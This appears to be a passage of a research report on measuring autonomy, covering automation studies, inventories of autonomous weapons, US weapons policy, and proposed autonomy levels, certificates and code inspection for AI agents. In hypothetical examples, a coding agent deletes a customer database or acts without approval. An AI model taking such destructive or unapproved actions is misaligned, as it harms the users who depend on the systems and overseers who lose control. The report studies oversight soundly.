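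Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulator study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or makes an error. In that study, the valve failed while the procedure system went on working. Better help could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve, but this wouldn't show how people cope when the help is wrong.

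The same distinction applies to coding agents. If a developer uses an agent to repair a website that has gone down, the outage is the problem the agent is there to solve. If the agent deletes the customer database during the repair, the automation has failed. If a study showed that repairs were faster with auto-approve, we could not infer from that how quickly developers notice a deleted database.

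Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew how important various readings were, not whether they knew what the readings were. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the benefit the lumberjack model predicts. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference after the valve failed. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the model, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight.

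The point about the valve shows that the experiment did not refute the model, but it isn't evidence for the model either. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say it is an open issue whether the model applies to such work. The lumberjack effect therefore has decent support for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but there is very little evidence for or against it in professional work.

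### What the objections mean for measurement

This dispute matters for measurement mainly because it limits what anyone can infer from a level. Suppose Anthropic found that the share of edits Claude Code makes without approval had doubled in a year. That figure could accurately measure exercised autonomy even if levels predicted nothing about human performance, but it wouldn't show that developers had become worse at catching the agent's mistakes. Researchers would have to measure that separately, for instance by planting errors and counting how many developers found. The complaints that levels lead to brittle designs or give engineers too little guidance also don't affect the measurement's accuracy.

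The Defense Science Board's objection rules out a single score for a whole system. Kaliardos shows how much such a score leaves out, even for cars. Driving has three main functions (controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events), each with a normal mode and a fallback. Someone or something must also judge whether conditions suit each of these six. That makes 12 items to assign to a person or a machine, or 24 if deciding and acting count separately. J3016 reduces all the possible combinations to six levels. Kaliardos thinks this may suit J3016's purpose of helping engineers talk about cars, but notes that FAA staff who approve aircraft designs don't use such categories. They examine potentially hundreds of functions and subfunctions in detail.

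Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels are not consistently ordinal: it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher. Airlines ran into this problem. According to an FAA working group quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation and later gave them up. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations have no single order. An aircraft with both the autopilot and the automatic throttle on is more automated than one with only one of them on, but it isn't obvious whether the autopilot alone is more automation than the automatic throttle alone.

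An analyst can rank Claude Code's two settings without weighting the stages, because auto-approve is higher at one stage and lower at none. The same rule can be used to compare other systems, but it ranks a smaller share of pairs as the number of functions grows. If a person or a machine can do each of four functions, there are 16 possible arrangements and 120 pairs of arrangements, of which the rule can rank 65, or 54 per cent. With ten functions, it can rank only 11 per cent. The rule would probably do better in practice, because real systems are not random combinations. It can also always rank two versions of a system that differ in a single setting.

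For the remaining pairs, which agent ranks higher can depend on how much weight an analyst gives each function. Suppose one agent edits and tests code without approval but needs approval to release it to customers. Another needs approval to edit or test code but not to release it. If the three functions count equally, the first agent scores two out of three and the second scores one. If releasing code counts three times as much as each of the others, the first scores two out of five and the second scores three. A published ranking of this kind therefore needs to include the weights used.

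An ordered scale remains reasonable within a single function. Slides from NASA give the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low level it offers options, such as climbing or turning left, and at a high level it decides and sometimes carries out the decision. Few people would dispute that order. For a coding agent, similar scales could cover editing files, running commands and releasing code, each ranging from "asks every time" to "never asks". They would not show whether the person asked had anything to contribute, which interdependence analysis was designed to determine.

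## What have inventories of autonomous functions in weapons measured?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), delegates to the early expert meetings usually mentioned the same two or three existing weapons, including Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radar stations and dives into them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted more data on what armed forces already had. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, compiled an inventory in response, and SIPRI published another in 2017. These inventories record which functions each military system can perform without a person, rather than giving a whole vehicle one level of autonomy, a practice the Defense Science Board had criticised.

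### SIPRI's count of 381 systems

By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset for SIPRI contained 381 military systems, including some still under development. They concentrated on twelve of the largest arms-producing countries. They found that 175 systems were armed and 195 were unarmed, but could not determine whether the other 11 were armed. They included unarmed systems, such as surveillance drones and supply robots, partly because someone might arm them later.

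They coded five areas separately:

| Area | Examples of functions | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Following a route or a soldier | 277 |
| Targeting | Finding, tracking or choosing targets, and in some cases attacking them | 154 |
| Intelligence | Detecting intruders, or objects on the sea surface | 56 |
| Interoperability | Exchanging target information with other machines | 55 |
| Health management | Recharging, or detecting an engine failure | 42 |

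The last column adds up to 584 because many systems had functions in more than one area.

Each figure covers machines with very different abilities. Most military systems with autonomous navigation follow coordinates that a person has entered, and Boulanin and Verbruggen doubt that this is truly autonomous. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, can plan its own route, although an operator still sets the speed, altitude and objective. Both kinds count towards the 277. One example under intelligence is a small drone whose sensor can tell water from everything else but can't tell one floating object from another.

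For targeting, they also recorded what happens once the machine has found a target:

| What public sources showed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Armed; the software advises an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Armed; the system can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Armed; the software advises an operator, but it is unclear whether the system can also attack without one | 31 |
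| Not confirmed as armed | 24 |

The share of the 175 armed systems that can attack without a person depends on the 31 unclear systems, most of them for air defence. It is 28 per cent (49 systems) if none of the 31 can, and 46 per cent (80 systems) if all of them can. Readers can calculate this range only because SIPRI reported the unclear cases separately. Boulanin and Verbruggen write in a footnote to the 49 that they could not determine whether the targeting software was connected to automatic firing controls. The footnote is probably in the wrong place, because that description fits the 31 unclear systems much better.

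Boulanin and Verbruggen took their information from trade guides, newspapers, company websites, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but struggled to find or verify the details for many of them, so they used a colour code to grade the information's reliability. This was sensible because a manufacturer may exaggerate what its weapon can do, and three newspaper articles may all rely on the same press release.

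Public sources also leave out some functions. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspect that their figure for health management is too low, because journalists and sales brochures seldom mention such functions. A robot may be able to recharge itself even if the dataset doesn't record it.

SIPRI counted each weapon design once, regardless of how many machines were built or how often they were used. The dataset includes 17 active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles by shooting at incoming rockets and missiles. All 17 can do this without a person, because there is no time to consult one. Only seven were in use. Three were still under development, six had been developed but never acquired or used, and one had been retired.

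### How inclusion rules change the totals

Roff's dataset contained 284 weapons. She told Conn that it covered weapons deployed by the five largest exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany) and made by their main manufacturers. She coded each weapon yes or no on about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing, identifying targets and firing. She then combined these into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons rated high on the first two, but few if any had self-determination.

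Separate indices avoid the middling scores that a single scale can produce, but each index still loses some information. Two weapons could have the same self-determination score, one because it can revise its plan and the other because it can communicate with other weapons.

A later inventory covered a single type of weapon. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle over an area, find a target and crash into it. The three inventories had different rules for what to include:

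| | SIPRI | Roff | Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 381 | 284 | 24 |
| Where the systems come from | Mainly twelve arms-producing countries | Main manufacturers in five exporting countries | A worldwide selection |
| Unarmed systems | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Guided missiles and bombs | Left out | Many included | Left out |

The totals therefore can't show whether autonomy in weapons grew or shrank between one inventory and the next. SIPRI left out guided munitions because mapping them would have required a separate study, and Boulanin and Verbruggen refer readers to Roff's dataset, which covers many of them. Roff, quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, defines homing as a weapon's ability "to direct itself to follow an identified target". By this definition, a missile that a person aims and fires can have an autonomous function. Boulanin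 and Verbruggen think it debatable whether guided munitions are autonomous weapons, since people usually assign their targets in advance.

Guided weapons were a large category to leave out. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that they made up 6 per cent of the munitions used in the 1990–91 Gulf War, while 96 per cent of American strikes in Syria in 2014 used them. Some choose their own targets. An operator gives the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, an area and a type of target, and the missile looks for a match. It has no mode in which a person must approve the attack, although an operator can choose to guide it with a laser. SIPRI's total includes loitering weapons but not the Brimstone, which works in much the same way.

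SIPRI also counted only loitering weapons that could stay in the air for more than 30 minutes. This excluded the American Switchblade, which can loiter for ten minutes. Bode and Watts had no such cutoff and included the Switchblade 300.

Roff's choice of countries had a bigger effect. SIPRI found only four operational loitering weapons that could find and attack targets without any human involvement, all of them Israeli. It also found three models of robotic sentry gun, all from Israel or South Korea. Neither country is among Roff's five, so none of these weapons would qualify under the rule she described, including the Harpy, the example delegates kept mentioning at the UN.

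The choice of which systems to count can change which function appears most common. Across all 381 systems in SIPRI's dataset, 73 per cent had autonomous mobility and 40 per cent had autonomy in targeting. Among the 175 armed systems the order reverses, with 47 per cent for mobility and 74 per cent for targeting.

### What a weapon can do and what its operators allow

Air defence systems detect and fire at incoming missiles or aircraft, typically in one of two modes. In the first, the operator must approve each launch. In the second, the system fires by itself once activated, while the operator watches and can abort. The choice of mode for the Patriot missile system depends on the threat and the circumstances. The US Navy reserves the fully automatic mode of its Aegis system for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that short-range guns such as the Phalanx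 normally run in the automatic mode because they are a ship's last line of defence, but the two researchers had too little information about the rules of engagement to compare systems in detail.

A "yes" for autonomous attack could therefore describe a system that runs in automatic mode every day or one that has only ever run in manual mode. One example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can detect a person up to 3 kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to warn intruders and shoot them without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added more restrictive modes. In the strictest one, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. According to the company, all its customers use that mode. If so, the gun exercises no autonomy in deciding to fire, although it has the function.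 But DODAAM has an interest in reassuring people, and a customer could presumably change the setting.

Two Israeli loitering weapons, the Harop and the Harpy, also raise the question of whether autonomous modes are used in practice. The Harop has an autonomous mode and another in which an operator supervises the attack and can call it off until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan used it against six Armenian targets in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in control. The older Harpy is a standard example of an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

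An inventory of functions therefore comes closest to measuring capability, but it relies on descriptions rather than tests. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite research that found target-recognition software reliable in good weather against a plain background, but much more prone to false detections in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. A yes-or-no code doesn't record this difference in reliability. The available modes show how much autonomy an operator could grant, and the selected mode shows how much they have granted. Measuring exercised autonomy would require records of individual engagements, which armed forces rarely publish.

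A researcher who knew the mode would still not know how well the people involved understood the situation. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. The ship's Aegis system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the crew mistook it for an attacking combat aircraft and decided to fire.

### Human control over loitering munitions

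In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Richard Moyes, who worked for the campaign group Article 36, tried to specify what human control would require. Their list includes predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user and an opportunity to intervene in time. Predictability might be coded from a weapon's design, but the opportunity to intervene also depends on the situation, such as how fast the target is moving and what else the operator has to watch.

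Bode and Watts tried to connect the functions they catalogued to human control. At least 16 states had acquired the weapons they studied. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as keeping a human in the loop, with an operator who authorises the strike, watches through a data link and can abort if the situation changes. Bode and Watts accept that these weapons don't fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person authorises the strike. But they argue that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over some attacks, and may have made it "more nominal than meaningful".

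They argue that when a weapon uses sensors to find targets, a larger search area and a longer search make it harder to predict where, when and against whom it will use force. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours. Someone who launches it in autonomous mode chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular target or the moment of attack. If it could loiter for only ten minutes, that person would have a much better idea of what was in the area. The nine-hour and ten-minute versions would both get a "yes" for autonomous attack, so an inventory should also record search time and area.

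Bode and Watts also examined the use of loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and raised concerns about attacks on people and in populated areas. They acknowledged that public sources limit what can be known about the quality of control in practice, and asked states to release more details, including how they train operators. Their evidence that these functions exist is therefore stronger than their evidence that operators now exercise less judgement. To test the second claim, researchers would need data such as how long operators looked at a target before approving a strike and how often they aborted strikes.

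More autonomy in these weapons doesn't necessarily mean more AI, because older forms of automation can also find a radar station and steer towards it. Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies in only two of the systems they studied, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

### Ukraine and the software behind the drone

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how many people a drone strike still involves. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A typical mission has a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack, so one small piloted drone hitting one target involves three to six people. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, so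 many of these drones could get a "yes" for targeting in an inventory even though a commander decides whether to attack.

CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's fielded systems are. At one point it reports that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy from planning to attack, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later it claims that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Perhaps "fully autonomous" has a looser meaning in the second passage, but a researcher could not classify the V2U's autonomy from these descriptions.

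The paper mainly proposes counting targeting software as a weapon, along with the drones and munitions it commands. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers. It now combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. CSIS expects this kind of software to eventually select targets and assign weapons to them without an operator. If a program picked a target and sent a simple drone to hit it, someone who inspected only the drone would miss the most important decision.

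This argument is persuasive, and it follows from coding by function. If the function being coded is target selection, it shouldn't matter whether the computer that does it is inside the drone or in a distant building. Boulanin and Verbruggen had already gone partway in this direction at SIPRI. They define a weapon system as something that can include several platforms along with their sensors, firing controls and communication links, so the radar and launcher of an air defence system belong to one entry. CSIS would extend this to software that commands many weapons from different manufacturers.

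Defining an autonomous weapon as software, as CSIS proposes, would also make counting harder. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone. If one program selected targets for all of them, an inventory could record one autonomous weapon (the program), 400 (the drone types) or 401 (both). The definition also varies within the paper. CSIS first limits it to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but then extends the rules to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". The broader version could include a program that only supplies a map. The narrower version would be much more useful for measurement, because it specifies which functions to look for.

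### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

CSIS wants the change made in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The directive is the source of the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon is able to do, so a Super aEgis II would meet it even if its owner always kept it in the strictest mode.

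Roff told Conn that "select" is also unclear, because it might mean no more than "detect". The ICRC's definition is similar but spells out the two critical functions. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against it or damaging it. Coders would probably agree more often if they recorded each of these steps separately than if they had to decide what "select" means.

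According to the national-security website Lawfare, the directive determines when a weapon needs an extra level of review before development. It doesn't ban any type of weapon. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required this review. Either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers it, or the department had granted waivers. The number of reviews would therefore be a poor measure of how many autonomous weapons exist. SIPRI's 49 systems come from several countries and are mostly defensive, and some types are decades older than the directive.

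The Pentagon issued a new version of the directive in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls it the first major update since 2012. Garamone (2023), in the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, describes the core of the policy as unchanged. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because people still could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. There appear to have been no public reports of a revised directive by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

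Annual revisions could make counts from different years hard to compare. If the Pentagon adopted the definition in CSIS's paper, for example, the number of American autonomous weapons could jump without any change in the arsenal. An inventory that stores a separate code for each function can avoid this problem, since researchers can apply the new definition to the old entries and recount. If the inventory stores only "autonomous" or "not autonomous", they would have to code every weapon again.

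### What carries over to AI agents

Researchers could use much of the same method for AI agents. They could list an agent's functions, mark the critical ones and grade the evidence for each entry. The weapons inventories also show why capability, permission and use need separate columns. Suppose a company has put Claude Code to work on the software behind its online shop. An entry for that deployment might contain these rows:

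| Function | Can the agent do it? | May it do so without approval? | Times it did so last month | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | Yes | Yes | 4,000 | Activity log |
| Releasing code to customers (critical) | Yes | No | 0 | Settings and activity log |
| Deleting customer data (critical) | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | A developer's recollection |

An inventory in SIPRI's style would fill in the second column and grade the evidence for each entry. An auditor should probably start with the third row, where nobody knows whether the agent can delete customer data, even though the 4,000 edits might look like the most important entry. Leaving the row out, or entering "no" for lack of evidence, would hide that uncertainty.

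A list of functions would be much less stable for AI agents than it is for weapons. Air defence systems still operate on the same principle as the Mark 56, which American engineers invented during the Second World War, so an entry for one can stay accurate for years. A developer can give a coding agent a new function in an afternoon by connecting it to a payment system, so each entry for an agent would need a date and a record of the tools connected at the time.

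There is also no agreed list of critical functions for AI agents. Selecting and attacking targets are critical functions for any weapon because they determine who or what gets hurt. The harm a coding agent's command can do depends on where the agent is working, so researchers would have to decide which functions are critical for each deployment, or at least each kind of deployment.

Counting AI agents by design would also reveal very little about how much autonomy they exercise. SIPRI could count each weapon model once because its built-in functions are largely the same wherever an army uses it. Claude Code would be a single entry in such a list, even though its customers may supervise it very differently. An inventory of AI agents therefore needs to count deployments, using a sample because nobody could list them all.

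The evidence about AI agents could be much better, however. Boulanin and Verbruggen had to work from brochures and press reports, but software can record every tool call an agent makes and whether a person approved it. Companies that keep such logs could fill in the fourth column directly, though outside researchers would still depend on what they choose to share.

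## Can an AI agent be assigned a level of autonomy?

A full inventory of one deployment could run to dozens of rows. Several groups of AI researchers have instead proposed giving each agent a single level of autonomy, much as SAE International assigns levels to driving features. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

### Five roles for the user

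| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | Controls the user must have | Example (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Planning, and invoking or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work | Taking over or handing back work; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of it and asks for advice | Ways to give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
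| L4 | Approver | The agent, unless it gets stuck or needs approval | Approving consequential actions; setting when the agent must ask | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one imaginary agent whose model and tools never change. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At L2, the user and the agent edit a plan together and split the tasks. If the agent hits a paywall, it leaves the user to decide whether the article is worth getting.

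The L3 agent does most of the research itself but asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can request changes but may no longer be able to take over or edit the work directly. The L4 agent chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At L5 the agent writes the whole report alone, and the user can only read its activity log or shut it down.

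### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to work without the user. They argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent stop for feedback at regular intervals, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which, as they use the term, depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An L5 rating is therefore not evidence that an agent can do much damage.

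Their definition of a user causes a problem for measuring exercised autonomy, because a user can be a person or another AI agent, whichever made the request. If one coding agent gives jobs to a second and approves each of its commands, the second agent could be rated L1, the lowest level, although no person has approved anything. Anyone who wants to know how much people supervise agents would need to record whether each user is human.

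### Certificates and assisted evaluations

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change. Coding agents gain tools so often that renewals could still take up much of the certifier's time.

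A certifier would need a way to determine the level. Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI stands by to help:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, the helper starts giving approvals and rejections, as an L4 user would.
3. The helper becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches the threshold. A log of the help given then determines the level.

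This procedure brings capability back into the measurement. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent. An agent that completes 85 per cent of the tasks alone but 95 per cent with approvals is L4. If a better model raises its unassisted score to 92 per cent, the agent becomes L5, even though nobody has changed when it consults the user. Lowering the threshold to 80 per cent instead would also make it L5.

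The procedure measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, so it is also the wrong test for a certificate, which limits how much the agent may do alone. An agent that fails most tasks without help can still be left running without it, and may do a lot of harm. A more relevant test would withhold approval for a consequential step and check whether the agent stops.

### Autonomy as one part of a profile

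*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts its autonomy levels from the driving automation scale. It also rates agents on efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Each of the four properties has its own scale from 0 to 5, and the four scores form an agent's profile.

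| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only play Go and Claude can operate a computer. The other columns show this difference, which is a good reason to publish a profile instead of a single level.

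The individual scores are harder to defend. An agent at level 4 can do all its tasks in certain circumstances, which seems to describe AlphaGo, since it chooses every move in a match. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 3 because people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Their efficacy scale also has a gap. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones where the agent affects the world through people, but a coding agent that deletes a live customer database doesn't fit any of these well.

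Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect an agent's profile to change when developers give it new tools or deploy it differently, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. They leave open when a modified agent counts as a different one.

### Autonomy as a deployment choice

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a third scheme as part of a larger one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. It rates a system's performance against that of skilled adults and rates autonomy separately, from level 0, where a person does everything without AI, to level 5, where the AI is fully autonomous.

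In their account, better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people choose which level to use. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive or a driving enthusiast might want a car with no automation. Likewise, people could build an AGI and not let it act alone, or give it different levels of autonomy in different circumstances.

Feng and colleagues suggest that earlier schemes, including the one by Morris and colleagues, treat powerful models as useful mainly at the higher levels of autonomy. That seems unfair, because Morris and colleagues explicitly recommend lower levels for some tasks even when the AI could manage a higher one. The two groups mostly agree that autonomy is a choice, but Morris and colleagues put more weight on the capabilities that make a given choice workable, such as knowing when to ask for help.

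### How far the schemes agree

Lassiter and Bent sort these schemes by whether they describe the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role or the user's role. The table lines up the schemes' numbered levels from 1 to 5.

| Level | Tasks the AI can do (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single task | Tool | Operator |
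| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Most tasks, with input on critical decisions | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Agent | Observer |

All three schemes run from close human direction to none, but the same number can mean different things. "Consultant" is level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where a person consults the AI, and level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where the AI consults a person. The OECD scale that Lassiter and Bent also reproduce has only four levels, based on whether a person must approve an action or can stop it.

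The schemes differ most at their top levels. Morris and colleagues expect a level 5 agent to know when to consult people. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an L5 agent cannot consult them, and one that asks for advice would be L3 or L4. This may explain why Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while another 2026 paper rates several deployed products L5.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. To be included, an agent had to have at least "intermediate autonomy", which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The index treats this as equivalent to L2 on Feng's scale. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as an AI that does most tasks independently and needs input only for critical decisions, which sounds more like L3 or L4. If the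 inventor of one scale and his co-authors can plausibly be two levels off when converting from another, comparing scores across scales by number alone is unreliable.

### Fitting a coding agent to a level

Suppose Claude Code edits and tests a program freely but must ask before releasing it to customers. This fits L4 well, since the user's role is to approve a consequential action. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it is probably level 3, because the agent does most tasks but depends on a person for a critical one. On the OECD scale, the release is "human-in-the-loop", while the edits are at a higher level.

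L4 fits, but it doesn't specify which step needs approval. An agent that asks before releasing code and one that asks only about the format of a report could both be L4. As with the older scales, a single level for the whole system hides the function that matters most. A short note, such as "L4, asks before release", would fix much of this.

Claude Code is harder to assign a level when the user must approve every command. Approving each action is an L1 control, but an L1 user also does the planning, and here Claude Code plans the repair itself. A rater who looked at approvals would choose L1, while one who looked at planning would choose L3 or L4.

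Auto-approve is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The agent runs commands without asking, which suggests L4, but it may ask for clarification, as at L3, and the developer can stop it and edit the files by hand, as at L2. If the developer goes home, the agent is unsupervised in practice, but it still isn't L5 because the design gives the user ways to get involved. Feng and colleagues' levels describe what a user is supposed to be able to do, so an agent's level need not change when the user stops doing it.

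Staufer and colleagues give an agent a range of levels when its settings can be changed. They rate Claude Code L1 in a planning mode, where it resembles a chatbot, and up to L4 with auto-approve. They rate ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4 and the browser agent Perplexity Comet L4 to L5. HubSpot Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and L5 once events such as a database change start that agent automatically.

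These ranges are more accurate than single levels, but Claude Code's range excludes only L5. A developer who approves every command for half an hour and then switches on auto-approve stays within that range throughout, as does one who never changes the settings. To distinguish between them, a researcher would again need to assign levels to shorter periods.

### Would independent raters agree?

There appears to be no published study in which independent raters assigned any of these levels to the same deployed agents and reported how often they agreed. The AI Agent Index comes closest. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the annotators resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent. But reviewing someone else's answer is easier than producing one independently, and the fields include plain facts such as release dates and prices. The low rate is therefore weak evidence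 that the levels are reliable.

Two studies of related judgments found very different levels of agreement between raters. Both used Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) studied how much AI autonomy software developers will accept. Two researchers independently re-coded the answers of 67 of its 448 participants into levels, and alpha across three sets of ratings was 0.93. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least two AI experts judged how much human involvement various work tasks would need. Alpha was only 0.51, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews where ratings were far apart.

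The first study rated preferences that people had described in writing, and the second rated what would be feasible. Neither rated an agent in use. Still, they suggest that raters can apply this kind of scale consistently when the material specifies who decides what, and that they may agree less when they have to judge that for themselves. Product pages for AI agents often leave out such details. Researchers could measure agreement with a small test in which two people separately assign levels to the same 30 agents.

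### Levels in rules

Levels are still attractive for governance because a buyer can understand "L4" after reading one paragraph, and a regulator can attach duties to it before release, when there are no usage records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such gradations, regulators could apply identical standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. They suggest periodic review for level 1 agents, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent for level 4.

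*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which is different from the robot proposal also called ARC, already uses Feng and colleagues' levels in a rule for companies. An assessor picks the agent's level and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent is high-risk if it is at L5 or scores 3 on any dimension, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset one serious danger.

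The lower levels seem to have no effect on an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues intend L3 and L4 to raise an agent from low to medium risk in borderline cases, but their rule leaves no borderline cases, because a single score of 2 already makes an agent medium-risk and an agent with all 1s averages 1, below the cutoff of 1.5. Only the boundary between L4 and L5 can change the tier, and a company could move an agent across it by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously. One of the twelve dimensions covers real-time oversight, so an honest assessor could still catch this.

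A level is more useful in a rule when it sets a limit that software enforces. If Claude Code cannot release a program until someone approves it, a certifier can verify that before any customer uses the agent, and the limit holds whatever other settings a customer picks. This caps the autonomy a customer can grant, but how much the agent exercises can still vary. One customer may let the agent work up to the limit every day, while another approves every edit.

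## What do an agent's code and tools show before it runs?

If an agent's software enforces an approval step, that step appears in its code or settings, where an inspector can look for it without running the agent. Cihon and colleagues developed a set of scores based on this kind of inspection. Other researchers have since scanned thousands of projects automatically, catalogued commercial products from their documentation, and counted the tools that developers publish for agents to use.

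### Scoring five attributes

Cihon and colleagues score an agent's orchestration code, the software around the model, on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
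| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the computer it runs on | Can reach both the internet and that computer |
| Orchestration | Follows a fixed sequence | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
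| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

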